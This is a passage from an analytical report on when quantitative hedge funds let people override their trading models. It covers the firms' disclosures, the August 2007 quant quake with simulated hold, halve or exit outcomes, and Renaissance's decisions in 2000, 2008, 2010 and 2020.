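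On its marketing page, D. E. Shaw cites its analysts' knowledge of unusual events as a reason for hybrid strategies. It describes its systematic strategies in terms of hypothesis testing and statistical robustness, and does not mention analysts correcting the models' output. The page alone gives the impression that judgement belongs in the hybrid funds, but the press interview suggests that executives overrule algorithms fairly freely.

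The market turmoil of 1998 may have shaped D. E. Shaw's attitude. It nearly destroyed the firm, which had made many of the same trades as the failed hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and had borrowed on a similar scale. Eddie Fishman, who sits on the five-person committee that runs the firm day to day, told the newspaper that the lessons "served us well in subsequent crises". The article does not state whether the committee has to approve overrides.

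Former senior D. E. Shaw executives started Two Sigma, a large rival quantitative hedge fund. According to the article, Two Sigma has "eschewed" their old firm's hybrid methods. This refers to the kinds of strategy Two Sigma runs and doesn't establish whether anyone there can stop a model in an emergency.

### Cogence, a fund with no model to overrule

In September 2025, D. E. Shaw was raising between $3bn and $5bn for the D. E. Shaw Cogence Fund, according to unnamed people with knowledge of the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *DE Shaw Raising $5 Billion in First Hedge Fund Run by Humans* (2025). They said that human traders would make all the fund's decisions and that trading would start on 1 October. Hedgeweek's *DE Shaw to launch first human led hedge fund*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the traders would use fundamental analysis to choose shares and credit investments,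 and would judge risk, price and timing as they went. The analyst Ghose (2025), in *D.E. Shaw*, described the fund as purely discretionary, with no systematic component.

The reports don't show that D. E. Shaw started Cogence because it doubted its models. According to Hedgeweek, the firm already managed more than half of its hedge fund capital through discretionary strategies. Cogence was new because it was a multi-strategy fund that used only those strategies. Hedgeweek's figure doesn't establish a recent shift away from models either. The Financial Times put the quantitative share at about half of the firm's assets in 2019, but its total included money outside the hedge funds, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Investors may have wanted more of a kind of trading the firm already did. The fund was oversubscribed, and D. E. Shaw had kept its two main hedge funds largely closed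 to new money for a decade.

Cogence also provides no evidence about overrides, because it has no model to overrule. If it does well, that will be evidence of the skill of D. E. Shaw's traders, but they might still do harm by interfering with the firm's algorithms. As the theory of overrides suggests, finding good trades and picking out a model's bad ones are different skills.

The firm's 2026 change to its redemption terms may affect future overrides more, because it reduces the pressure to sell in a crisis. Hedgeweek's *DE Shaw extends redemption timelines, shutters funds* reports that D. E. Shaw is making investors wait longer to withdraw money, which it says will make portfolios more stable in times of stress. The firm is also closing its Valence and Multi-Asset funds and offering their investors a move into Cogence or its older Composite and Oculus funds.

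### Man AHL: what counts as a malfunction

Man AHL's filings describe what can go wrong in great detail but include very little about who may act. Man-AHL Diversified I's 10-Ks for 2020 and 2025 give the basic rule in the same words, describing investment decisions as "entirely driven by mathematical models." The policy may have stayed the same through those years, or the firm may simply have started each year's filing from a copy of the last.

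The 2025 filing calls errors, omissions, imperfections and malfunctions in models and data "System Events". The adviser looks for them through testing and real-time monitoring, and builds safeguards into the code. When someone detects one, an escalation committee of "appropriate senior personnel" oversees a review of its possible causes. The adviser may then decide, in its sole discretion, not to fix it. The adviser generally does not assess an event's potential impact, and it does not expect to tell investors about the events it finds.

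The committee's stated job is to oversee the review, which is different from approving an intervention. Man AHL's programme trades around the clock, so someone must be able to stop a faulty system before senior staff can meet. The managers mention tools for human intervention in "significant system malfunctions", but don't specify who can use them or whether that person needs a colleague's agreement.

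It is also hard to know what counts as a malfunction. Man-AHL Diversified I says that in unlikely scenarios, often involving market disruption, the models may produce unexpected results that "may or may not be System Events". While the copper fund's volatility rule lags behind the market, the code is doing what its designers intended, so on a narrow reading nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has a stated reason to step in. Renaissance's brochure explicitly covers this case, in which the risk is higher than the model estimates. Man AHL could still act under its right to modify its strategies, but its filings do not describe an emergency cut as a normal use of judgement.

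How a mistake is classified can determine who pays for it. Suppose a wrong price gets into the data, and the model buys $10m too much copper, which then falls by 5%. That is a System Event, and the partnership's investors bear the $500,000 loss unless the adviser was negligent, breached its fiduciary duty or committed wilful misconduct. If the models and data were fine but the fund bought the extra copper because of a mistake in execution, that would be a trade error. Under the adviser's internal policies, the adviser normally bears the loss from a trade error and the partnership generally keeps any gain, though the general partner, which belongs to the same group as the adviser, can decide otherwise. It's not obvious which category, if either, would cover a deliberate override that lost money.

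AHL Partners' brochure also gives far more space to risks than to procedures. The table of contents shows more than fifty pages on the risks of the firm's strategies, while the firm's policies on trade errors and System Events fit on a single page.

The people who intervene need not work for Man AHL. AHL Partners gets its risk management and some of its trading from central teams at Man Group. Greg Bond, the group's chief investment officer, says on LSEG's podcast *Centuries of Strategy* that both systematic and discretionary managers hand their orders to a trading desk. Clients with separately managed accounts can set restrictions and send written instructions. Some clients receive only a recommended portfolio from AHL Partners, which has no authority to trade for them. These clients can ignore the model whenever they like, and the firm's own trading records would not show an override.

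In interviews, executives describe their attitudes more than their rules. John reports in *Hedge funds embrace machine learning, but humans are still in charge* that Tim Wong, then Man AHL's chairman, warned of dangers in leaving people out entirely. In the Risk.net article *Robo traders not so different from us, says Man AHL risk chief*, the firm's risk chief compared monitoring machine-learning models to monitoring human portfolio managers. People also approve new models before they trade. The Transcript Desk reports in *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth* that a system of AI agents at Man Group has produced 15 to 20 trading models that passed human review. This review controls changes to the models and comes before any question of an override.

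Bond's interview is the most useful source on switching strategies off. The podcast's host suggested that AHL takes emotion out of trading altogether. Bond did not respond to that and talked instead about trend models' lookback periods and the number of markets they cover. Later, he said that some strategies will struggle in certain markets, but that a group willing to absorb the losses and keep them gets long-term diversification. He contrasted this with leaving a type of strategy because it has fallen out of favour. Bond was describing how Man Group builds funds from many strategies, so he was expressing a general preference, not a rule for Man AHL's models. He also thinks that large language models are narrowing the gap between systematic and discretionary investing.

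The filings show that people at Man AHL can respond to serious malfunctions and that senior staff oversee the reviews afterwards. The firm does not appear to have published a rule on who may override a model that is working as designed, on what grounds, and with whose approval.

### Transtrend: the case against "the system says so"

Among systematic managers, the strongest public defence of intervention comes from Harold de Boer, architect of the main trading programme at the trend-following firm Transtrend. He begins his article *Does the Captain Still Fly?*, published by HedgeNordic in October 2022, with a questionnaire that the trade association AIMA provides for investors. Investors use it to ask what percentage of a strategy is systematic and what percentage is discretionary, and Transtrend had always answered "100 percent systematic". De Boer announces that the firm will change its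 answer to "100 percent systematic as well as 100 percent discretionary".

De Boer means that people set the rules that determine what Transtrend buys and sells, how much and when. Staff add and remove markets according to their views, and have never used a system to choose them. Over thirty years, they have adapted the trading rules whenever they felt it necessary. Clients allow this because they have given the firm discretion over their accounts, so de Boer moves from the legal sense of "discretion" to the ordinary one.

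Much of what de Boer describes is model change or system design rather than overriding. Removing a market is harder to classify, because staff might do it after a long review or because they dislike today's position. He gives no dates or examples to show which is more common.

He argues mainly that eliminating discretion relieves people of responsibility, because it allows them not to intervene when intervening would be the most prudent course. He would regard it as a serious problem if his staff, asked why the fund held a position, answered "because the system says so". He compares the trading system to an autopilot, and says passengers would not accept a pilot who disagreed with the plane's course but left it alone because the autopilot had chosen it. He claims that when investigators blame a crash on human error, the error is usually a failure to intervene.

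De Boer cites no figures for that claim, and his examples support opposite conclusions. He says the pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 were unable to take over from a misled autopilot. He also acknowledges that some people cite the Germanwings disaster of 2015, which a pilot caused deliberately, as a reason to stop pilots from overruling the machine. He respects their view but trusts people more than machines, partly because people can be held responsible.

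The comparison with flying fails in one important way, because a fund manager who dislikes a copper position cannot be as certain of the error as a pilot who sees a mountain ahead. The pilot will also soon learn whether turning was right, while the manager may need many years to find out whether her vetoes help. De Boer's argument is therefore most convincing for visible faults, such as a clearly wrong price, and least convincing for a position that merely looks unwise.

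A supporter of Simons's rule could also accept everything de Boer says about responsibility. Staff can be responsible for designing a system, testing it and noticing when its data are faulty, without the right to veto its trades. They cannot blame the system for a loss they should have foreseen when they built it. De Boer is right that "we never intervene" can serve as an excuse, but a manager who intervenes in every crisis has an equally good one, since she can always claim that the loss would have been worse without her.

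He suspects that fierce resistance to discretion is partly positioning, and says much the same about Transtrend's former answer on the questionnaire. His article is also positioning, since it presents experienced staff as part of what clients pay for.

### How far the statements can be trusted

Side by side, the statements contain plenty of reasons for stepping in and very few names of anyone with the authority to do it.

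| Firm | Kind of source | Stated grounds for stepping in | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance | Talk, 2014 | None | Nobody |
| Renaissance | Legal filing, 2020 | Risk the models understate, data and parameters, regulation, exceptional circumstances | The firm, with no person or committee named |
| D. E. Shaw | Press interview, 2019 | Common sense, as after Crimea and the Volkswagen scandal | Not stated |
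| D. E. Shaw | Marketing page | An event that analysts know about and a forecast misses, in hybrid strategies | Not stated |
| Man AHL | Legal filing, 2025 | Significant system malfunctions | Not stated, though a senior committee oversees reviews afterwards |
| Transtrend | Article by its own manager, 2022 | Staff disagree with what the system is doing | Staff, with no procedure described |

The filings probably make intervention sound more available than it is. Investors have no reason to complain if Renaissance reserves the power to intervene and never uses it, but if it had promised never to intervene and then cut its positions in a crisis, those who missed the rebound could have accused it of breaking its word. The same reasoning explains the catch-all for exceptional circumstances and Man AHL's warning that some errors may go undetected. Speeches and interviews are biased by what the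 speaker wants to sell. Simons was describing scientific discipline and D. E. Shaw's executives were describing common sense, both of which appeal to investors.

It is harder to tell how often firms override their models, because "rare", "on occasion" and "frequently" have no common unit. Suppose a fund has 2,000 equal positions, and its analysts exclude one stock every trading day and restore it a week later. They make about 2,500 overrides in ten years, but only five stocks, or 0.25% of the portfolio, are missing at any moment. A second fund leaves every trade alone for ten years, except for one week when a manager halves all its positions. Her change averages about 0.1% of the holdings over the decade. Yet it saves 10% of the fund's capital if the fund would have lost 20% that week, and costs 10% if it would have gained 20%. The first fund could truthfully call its overrides frequent and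 the second could call its own rare, though the second fund's single override may matter far more to investors.

None of these sources reports the results of overrides either. A firm could publish how many overrides it made in a year and what a paper-traded copy of the model would have earned without them, and neither figure would reveal its trading signals. Renaissance tells investors that it generally will not disclose its funds' positions and transactions, which they would need in order to calculate the effect of overrides themselves.

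## August 2007: one week in which many quant funds had to choose

On Tuesday 7 August 2007, quantitative stock funds began losing money at a rate that was close to impossible according to their risk models, even though the wider stock market rose that day. The losses continued until Thursday, and on Friday many of the affected prices reversed. During those days, people at each fund had to decide whether to leave the models running, shrink the positions or close them. The "quant quake" is a rare chance to compare such decisions because one shock hit many similar portfolios at once.

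### How one fund's selling became everyone's loss

Quant stock funds tend to own the same stocks. Their researchers test ideas on the same price and accounting history, so they find many of the same patterns. They also often build portfolios with the same commercial risk software. In June 2007, Renaissance and its rival AQR Capital Management shared four of their ten largest stock holdings, according to *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets* (Teitelbaum, 2007).

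The best-known explanation of what happened next comes from Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*. They think a bank's trading desk or a multi-strategy fund had lost money on mortgage-related debt in July. Valuing a portfolio takes several working days after a month ends, so the managers may not have seen the full loss until around 7 August. They then sold their stock portfolio, which was much easier to sell than the debt, to raise cash or reduce risk. *Fast-moving Markets*, a review by the index provider MSCI, also traces the selling to multi-strategy funds that needed cash.

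Suppose the first seller owned $1bn of cheap stocks and was short $1bn of expensive ones. To get out, it had to sell the cheap stocks, which pushed their prices down, and buy back the expensive ones, which pushed theirs up. Every other fund with the same positions lost on both sides, whatever the market as a whole did. Some of those funds then sold too, because they had reached their lenders' limits or their managers were frightened. By the time the selling ended, prices were badly distorted, and they began to rebound.

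Khandani and Lo illustrate the point with an absurd strategy that buys stocks with odd identification numbers and shorts those with even ones. If it became popular and one large follower liquidated, all the others would lose money, and they would lose just as much if the strategy were brilliant. A loss of this kind is therefore very weak evidence about whether a model's predictions still work, which is what a manager deciding whether to switch it off would most like to know.

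Kane and Enos (2008), in *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity*, found a further sign of common selling. Portfolios that traded on different timescales and were usually uncorrelated became more than 80% correlated. Kane and Enos blame both deleveraging and panic selling.

### A simulation of the week

Khandani and Lo couldn't see any fund's holdings, so they simulated a simple strategy on US stocks. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better, in equal dollar amounts. The weight of each stock is:

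weight = −(stock's return yesterday − average return yesterday) ÷ number of stocks

A stock that beat the average by two percentage points gets a short position twice as large as one that beat it by one point. The strategy makes money when yesterday's moves reverse and loses when they continue, as they do when a large seller takes several days to finish selling. Its losses are therefore a reasonable sign of liquidations, though the simulation ignores trading costs and nobody could have earned its full returns.

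Leverage here means the total of long and short positions divided by capital. At 2:1, a fund with $100m of capital holds $100m of longs and $100m of shorts. At 8:1 it holds $400m of each, so its gains and losses are four times as large.

| Day | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | about +0.5% | about +2.0% |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
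| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Whole week, added up | −0.43% | −1.72% |

Monday's figures are calculated by subtraction from the weekly totals. At 2:1 leverage, the strategy lost 6.85% over the three bad days, or 7.6 standard deviations based on its 2006 volatility. It lost more among some medium-sized companies. In one such group the three-day loss was 9.33% at 2:1, which would be about 37% at 8:1. Khandani and Lo think statistical arbitrage funds favoured medium-sized companies because the largest stocks offered too little profit and the smallest were too hard to trade.

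The 8:1 figure is an inference, because funds didn't publish their borrowing. The strategy's average daily return had fallen from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, and a fund would have needed leverage of about 7.8:1 to make up the difference.

Khandani and Lo acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. They call their hypotheses tentative and note that people in the industry already knew what had happened but weren't free to disclose it. Their first draft is dated 20 September 2007, about six weeks after the event. The timing of the losses and the sharp reversal make a liquidation much more plausible than a coincidental failure of many models, but they don't show who sold first or why.

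Their follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?: Evidence from Factors and Transactions Data*, used portfolios based on five valuation factors and found evidence that the unwinding began in July and continued until the end of the year. It also found that traders who normally absorb temporary imbalances began withdrawing their capital on 8 August, which would have made every sale move prices further.

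### Hold, halve or exit

A hypothetical fund starts the week with $100m and runs the simulated strategy. After Thursday, narrowly the worst day, its manager can keep running the model at full size, halve the fund's positions or close them all. The table shows the fund's capital on Friday evening under each choice, assuming that its positions stay the same size in dollars until the manager acts and that her trades don't move prices.

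| Leverage on Monday | Leverage by Thursday night | Holds | Halves | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 2.1:1 | $99.6m | $96.6m | $93.7m |
| 4:1 | 4.6:1 | $99.1m | $93.2m | $87.3m |
| 8:1 | 10.7:1 | $98.3m | $86.4m | $74.6m |
| 12:1 | 19.4:1 | $97.4m | $79.7m | $61.9m |

At 8:1 leverage, halving the positions on Thursday night costs about $12m, and closing them all costs about $24m. Until she sells, prices may recover and reduce the fund's loss. Selling makes the loss on the sold positions permanent, because the fund no longer owns them when prices recover.

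When a manager sells matters as much as whether she sells. If the manager of the 8:1 fund had sold everything on Tuesday night, she would have ended the week with $97.4m, almost as much as if she had held. If she had halved her positions on Wednesday night, she would have ended with $92.2m. Early sellers missed the rebound but avoided most of the losses, while those who waited until Thursday took all the losses and missed some or all of the recovery.

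In this simulation, holding meant letting the model keep trading at full size through the worst losses it had ever had. The strategy chooses new positions every day, so Friday's 5.92% gain came from stocks that had moved sharply on Thursday. A manager who had stopped the system on Tuesday and kept its positions wouldn't have earned that gain.

Many funds couldn't do that. The second column shows how leverage rises when nobody trades, because the positions stay the same size while the capital behind them shrinks. If lenders had strictly enforced an 8:1 limit every night, the 8:1 fund would have had to sell a little each day and would have finished with about $94.6m, a tolerable cost. But lenders can tighten their terms in a crisis. If they had cut the limit to 4:1 on Thursday night, the fund would have had to sell 63% of its positions and would have finished with about $83.4m, even if its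 manager was certain that prices would recover.

Four more days like Thursday would have wiped out the 12:1 fund, and on Thursday night nobody knew that they wouldn't come. Suppose the manager had expected Friday to bring either a rebound of 5.92% or another loss of 2.86%, both at 2:1 leverage. Halving her positions would then have raised her expected capital only if she thought another loss was more than 67% likely. If she had expected a rebound no bigger than the possible loss, the threshold would have been 50%. The need to survive favours cutting even when a manager trusts her model, so it would lower both thresholds.

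Khandani and Lo judged that cutting risk before Thursday's trading "was both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". Each manager could reasonably want to own less, but all were trying to sell the same stocks, and their combined selling caused much of the loss each was trying to avoid.

### What Renaissance did

Peter Brown, then a senior executive at Renaissance and later its chief executive, gave the fullest first-hand account in a 2023 podcast interview with Goldman Sachs. He was flying home from a holiday when the losses began, and landed to a message that Jim Simons wanted him back as soon as physically possible. When he reached his office, Simons was there with Robert Mercer, another senior executive, and Paul Broder, the head of risk control. They were staring at screens through cigarette smoke.

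By Brown's account, Simons "was really scared" and wanted to cut positions sharply. So did Broder, but Brown discounted his view because a head of risk control is paid to avoid losses and always wants less risk. Mercer didn't object. Brown argued for holding the positions or even increasing them, because the model's predictions were larger than any he had seen. He lost three to one, and the firm kept cutting, though more slowly because of his objections, before prices came "roaring back".

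The size of the predictions was weak evidence on its own, because a model that buys fallen stocks will usually predict a larger gain the further they fall, and may keep doing so after the pattern it exploits has disappeared. Brown's better argument was that other investors with similar positions were dumping them and driving prices to ridiculous levels, which would explain both the losses and why they should reverse. He was right about the cause, but he couldn't have known how much more the others had to sell.

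Gregory Zuckerman gives a similar account in his book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. According to Jewish Insider's *In new book, Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager* (2019), Simons decided to sell more of the firm's equity positions until the market stabilised, and met with scepticism. The losses had hit both Medallion and the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund, which was open to outsiders. After both funds returned to profit, some people complained that they would have made more if Simons hadn't overridden the trading system. He replied, "I'd make the same decision again." Novel Investor's reading notes, *The Man Who Solved the Market by Gregory Zuckerman*, also say that Simons overrode the model.

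Bloomberg had published a different ending in 2016, in an article by Katherine Burton that Fin24 republished. Insiders told Bloomberg that Medallion had lost almost $1bn, about a fifth of the fund, within days. In this version, the executives prepared to sell and "were on the verge of capitulating when the market rebounded", and they learned not to mess with the models. *The Billion-Dollar Lesson*, a post on the financial blog The Reformed Broker, repeated that lesson and added that investors who don't borrow should never capitulate.

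The accounts agree that the losses frightened people at the top of the firm, but they disagree on whether the firm sold. Brown and Zuckerman are more believable than Bloomberg on the selling. Brown was in the room, and he admits to an intervention in the same interview in which he lists "no interference" among the firm's principles. Bloomberg relied on unnamed insiders, and Renaissance declined to comment. However, Brown has some interest in a story in which he alone was right, and Zuckerman's book may not be independent of Brown's account, since it could draw on him or on people who had heard his version.

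The accounts may be compatible. Brown said the firm "continued" cutting and Zuckerman wrote that Simons sold "more", so both imply that selling had begun before the decision. Some of it may have been automatic, because Novel Investor also records that Renaissance's system tended to reduce positions by itself when volatility surged or a strategy was failing. Bloomberg's insiders might have regarded early cuts as routine and counted only a wholesale sale as capitulation. Even so, when four executives settle by argument how fast to sell, they are overriding the system.

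If Brown and Zuckerman are right, Simons departed from the rule he described in his lecture roughly seven years later. The episode is closer to the exception for understated risk in the firm's 2020 legal filing. Brown described the same exception in the interview and called such occasions pretty rare.

The cost of the cuts is unknown because Brown gave no figure. Teitelbaum reported that Medallion had about $6bn in assets on 1 July and gained 3.9% in August. A $1bn loss would be a sixth of $6bn, close to Bloomberg's "one-fifth". If the whole loss came in August, the fund must have risen about 25% from its low by the end of the month, so Renaissance evidently kept much of its exposure or rebuilt it quickly. Bloomberg put Medallion's gain for the year at 85.9%.

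It is also unclear how close Medallion was to a forced sale. Bloomberg reported that its stock business typically used leverage of four to five times its capital. But Medallion held some of its stock positions through options on baskets of shares bought from banks, and it could lose no more on an option than the price it had paid. This limited what the fund could owe, though it could still have lost much of the capital it had put into the options.

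Brown later asked Simons, who was about to retire, whether he worried that Brown would be aggressive enough to blow up the firm. Simons answered that Brown had been so aggressive only because he knew Simons was determined to reduce risk. If Simons was right, Brown's position in the argument is poor evidence of what he would have done alone. The few people who reviewed the models' trading at Renaissance that week disagreed with one another, and the outcome was a compromise that none of them had proposed.

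### Selling out and selling down

The founder of WorldQuant, a quantitative firm in Connecticut then six months old, went much further than Simons. He writes in *Quake*, a chapter of his book, that he started liquidating the entire portfolio on Tuesday after heavy losses on Monday, giving up the year's profits. He relied partly on "observing the fear in people's eyes" and partly on his memory of 1998, when he had held on too long after Russia's default. On Thursday morning he re-entered the market with half the firm's capital.

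In Khandani and Lo's simulation, an 8:1 fund that followed that timetable, getting out by Tuesday night and running at half size on Thursday and Friday, would have ended the week with about $103.5m, more than a fund that never sold. The comparison is rough, because WorldQuant lost money on Monday, when the simulated strategy made some. The founder also took a few months to fully reinvest, so the cost of his exit continued after the crisis. He attributes his decisions to intuition shaped by experience, but one good result isn't enough to tell that from luck.

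Peter Muller ran Process Driven Trading (PDT), Morgan Stanley's main quantitative group, which managed about $6bn of the bank's money. *How Market Turmoil Waylaid the 'Quants'* (Patterson and Raghavan, 2007) reported that Muller had noticed in late July that strategies with steady records were faltering, and had picked up rumours that someone was trading giant positions similar to his. The article put PDT's losses between the last week of July and 9 August at roughly $500m.

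On its third-quarter earnings call, Morgan Stanley reported losses of about $480m for its quantitative strategies. An executive said the losses had peaked in early August and that later gains had reduced them, "albeit at much reduced positions". The bank had therefore cut its positions heavily before prices recovered, so it earned less from the recovery than it would have at full size. Its statement doesn't show whether Muller, his superiors or a coded limit ordered the cut. PDT still finished 2007 in profit, according to people close to it cited in InvestmentNews' *This crossword puzzle writer and poker champ generating 20% returns*.

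AQR is better documented on a different decision, whether to keep believing in its models. In September 2007 its co-founder Cliff Asness circulated a paper, AQR's *The August of Our Discontent* (2007), in which he asked how he knew that the problem was deleveraging and not bad stock picking. Time quoted the start of his answer, which was the size of the moves. He acknowledged that very large events happen more often than most models assume, so size alone couldn't have settled the question. He remained confident that cheap companies with good earnings and improving prices would outperform. In a retrospective, AQR's *The August of Our Discontent* (2017), he described an almost full recovery within a few weeks. A firm can keep faith in a model and still run it at a smaller size for a while, so neither statement shows that AQR held every position.

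Goldman Sachs had less freedom to choose. Bloomberg's 2016 article lists a $30bn Goldman operation among the large quant funds whose managers had to cut positions, which made the losses worse. Goldman's Global Alpha fund lost more than 25% in the first nine months of 2007, Teitelbaum reported, though not all of that came in one week. The bank's finance chief, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row" at the time.

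Khandani and Lo object to that description. A 25-standard-deviation event should essentially never happen, so anyone who sees several should conclude that the volatility estimate was wrong. Past returns included no example of so many leveraged funds selling the same stocks at once, so a model that estimated risk from them couldn't account for that danger. This supports Simons's instinct that the risk was greater than the system's estimate, and is compatible with Brown's view that the system's forecasts were still good.

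### How far the comparison goes

The week allows a comparison of firms that made different decisions, but the firms also had different leverage, lenders and holdings, which influenced those decisions. A manager with spare cash could more easily be patient, so if patient funds did better, the cash explains part of the difference. WorldQuant and Morgan Stanley are also hard to compare because one case covers a young firm's whole portfolio and the other covers one part of a large bank.

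The simulation also makes holding look unusually good, because its strategy trades on one-day reversals and recovered almost completely by Friday. Kane and Enos, who studied market-neutral portfolios more broadly, found that the gains on 10 and 13 August were weaker than the losses on the 8th and 9th. Evidence that selling continued until December suggests that a fund that held cheap stocks for months would have had a slower and less certain recovery if it had waited.

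Nearly all the detailed accounts come from people whose firms survived and prospered. A manager who refused to cut positions and lost his fund to its lenders is less likely to write a book or be asked about it on a podcast. The survivors also drew different lessons. Bloomberg's insiders came away trusting the models, WorldQuant's founder came away trusting his intuition, and Simons stood by his override even after it had apparently cost money.

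Everyone who tells the story knows about Friday's rebound, but managers deciding earlier in the week did not. Khandani and Lo ran the same strategy through August and September 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing, and found little or no effect on its returns. The most famous market crisis of the previous decade therefore gave managers of these funds no earlier rebound to go by. If the first seller had needed another week to finish, the funds that survived by holding their positions might have been destroyed.

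Brown said that Renaissance learned always to keep enough in reserve "to just hang on", which doesn't require predicting the next rebound. This is a reason for a fund to borrow less from the start, which means giving up some profit in ordinary years but lets its managers wait in a crisis.

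## Other cases of intervening or holding firm, from 2000 to 2026

Peter Brown lost the argument at Renaissance in August 2007, but he had won a similar one in 2000, after which the fund lost heavily. He describes the earlier episode in Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023), along with two later crises in which the firm pulled back. Many of the best-known cases after 2007 also come from Renaissance, because its funds for outside investors have had some extreme months and their returns tend to reach the press.

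### Renaissance in 2000, 2008 and 2010

When Brown arrived at Renaissance in 1993, its new system for trading stocks made money in simulation but had only ever lost money in live trading. The staff checked that the simulator and the live system agreed by reading the code very carefully, which Brown thought was hopeless. He and Robert Mercer rewrote the whole system, and in about 1996 the firm put them in charge of trading stocks. The rewrite was a change to the model, whereas vetoing trades in response to the early losses would have treated a software problem as a bad forecast.

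By March 2000 the system was doing extremely well and held large positions in internet stocks. The head of risk control told Brown their size worried him. Brown told him not to worry, because the computer knew what it was doing. Then the dotcom bubble burst. The firm lost heavily two days in a row, and Brown worked through both nights trying to understand why. On the third day, the head of production called him out of a meeting with Jim Simons to report another large loss. Simons said "It doesn't look good" as soon as he saw Brown come back.

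Brown says they got back to work and eventually got through it. He doesn't mention whether anyone cut the positions, how much the firm lost or how long the recovery took. The only decision he describes is his refusal to override before the losses. A couple of days later he told Simons that he had failed to appreciate the risk and offered to resign. Simons replied that the experience had made him far more valuable to the firm.

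Brown blamed himself for misjudging the risk, not for failing to forecast internet stocks better. The head of risk control was right, although that is less impressive if, as Brown says of people in that job, he always wanted to cut back, because he would then have warned before any crash. But this warning was about one specific concentration, which Brown could have checked himself. It also came before the fall, when cutting the positions would have cost the fund little.

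In the autumn of 2008 Brown felt secure about Renaissance's own positions, since it had kept more in reserve after 2007, but he and his colleagues were worried about the firms that held its money. If a broker fails, a fund may not get back all the margin it has left there. They questioned the firms they traded with and watched the price of insurance against their default. Two senior executives from one of these firms came to the New York office and assured them that the margin was safe. Brown was inclined to believe them, but Simons said that they wouldn't have asked for the meeting unless they were in real trouble, and that it was time to get out. Renaissance got out, and the other firm, which Brown doesn't name, disappeared shortly afterwards.

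In Brown's account, nobody changed the model's trades, so this was not an override. It is still a good example of judgement adding something that price data lacked. Healthy banks also send executives to calm nervous clients, so the visit was only weak evidence of trouble, but Simons didn't need proof to justify moving the margin. Suppose moving it elsewhere costs 0.1% of it and a failure would lose 20% of it. Then moving makes sense if the chance of failure is above 0.5%. Managers who veto a model's trades seldom get such favourable odds.

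Brown remembers the Dow Jones index dropping by 9% or 10% in the flash crash of 6 May 2010 and recovering about half an hour later. People at Renaissance saw trades at absurd prices and long delays in the price feeds, so the firm "sat out for a little while" and then resumed trading. Brown doesn't specify whether a person gave the order to stop, which would make this an override of the whole system, or a coded check on late data stopped the trading.

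The delays were a better reason to stop than the prices were. Suppose a model has an order to buy a stock at $39 and would cancel it if the stock began to collapse. If the price feed is half a minute late, the model doesn't cancel in time and buys at $39 while the stock is falling to $36. With accurate data, absurd prices might have been a chance to buy cheaply and sell half an hour later. Brown doesn't estimate what the firm gave up by waiting.

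Brown presents his "no interference" principle as protection against the overconfidence that comes with success, which is a different reason from Simons's argument about backtests. People at Renaissance know how to build large mathematical models, he says, but they don't know any economics and have no insight into the markets. Sitting out the flash crash is consistent with that view, because nobody needs insight into markets to notice that a price is late. Buying more in August 2007, as Brown wanted to, is harder to reconcile with it, because his case rested partly on a theory about what other investors were doing.

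### 2020: the hedges went wrong twice

The pandemic exposed a fault in how Renaissance Technologies' models controlled risk. The firm's Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund, or RIEF, owns more stock than it shorts, so it tends to lose when the market falls. The firm's March 2020 brochure gives RIEF's target as a beta of 0.4 or lower to the S&P 500. Beta measures how far a fund moves with the market, so a fund with a beta of 0.4 should lose about 4% when the market falls 10%. A fund can lower its beta by shorting the index.

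Renaissance told investors that its funds had been under-hedged when the market collapsed in March and over-hedged when it rebounded from April to June, according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance, Two Sigma Drop as Quants Navigate Chaos* (2020). The firm said its models had "overcompensated" for the original trouble.

An invented example shows how expensive this can be. A $100m fund is aiming for a beta of 0.4, and the market falls 30% and then rises 30%. If the hedge works, the fund drops to $88m and recovers to about $98.6m. Now suppose its true beta is 0.7 during the fall, because its stocks have become more sensitive to the market than the model estimates. The fund drops to $79m. The model's estimate of beta then rises, and the fund shorts much more of the index, which leaves it with a beta of only 0.1 during the rebound. It finishes at about $81.4m, a loss of nearly a fifth, while the market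 is down 9% overall.

The actual losses were about this large. Through October 2020, Renaissance's long-biased fund was down about 20%, its global equities fund about 25% and its market-neutral fund about 27%, while the S&P 500 returned 2.8% with dividends. It is odd that the market-neutral fund did worst, because such a fund should have little market exposure to hedge. Either the firm was also referring to hedges against other risks, or some of its forecasts had gone wrong too.

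Renaissance's brochure dated 30 March, in the middle of the turmoil, allowed senior people to step in when the trading models understated risk. It also warned that hedges can themselves cause substantial losses, and described performance as something that "can be, and currently is, volatile". The explanations that Bloomberg quotes are all about the models and don't mention anyone using the exception. A person could still have ordered some of the extra hedging in April, though "overcompensated" sounds like code responding to its own recent errors.

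The firm did announce research. In a September letter, it told clients it was not surprising that models trained on historical data performed abnormally in such an abnormal year. It had moved more people onto the funds, and its leaders had told researchers that understanding and addressing the problem was the company's "highest priority". About six months after the crash, the firm was preparing to change its models. Changing them then could not recover the lost money, but it could protect the funds in the next crash if the researchers didn't tailor the models too closely to one very strange year.

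Critics of human overrides usually complain that frightened people cut risk after a fall and then miss the rebound. In 2020 Renaissance's code seems to have done the same without human intervention. The volatility rule in the copper example has a milder form of this fault, because it also reacts late. A rule may therefore react as badly as a panicky manager. A calm manager could have helped by adding hedges early in March and removing them in April, but she would have had to time both decisions correctly.

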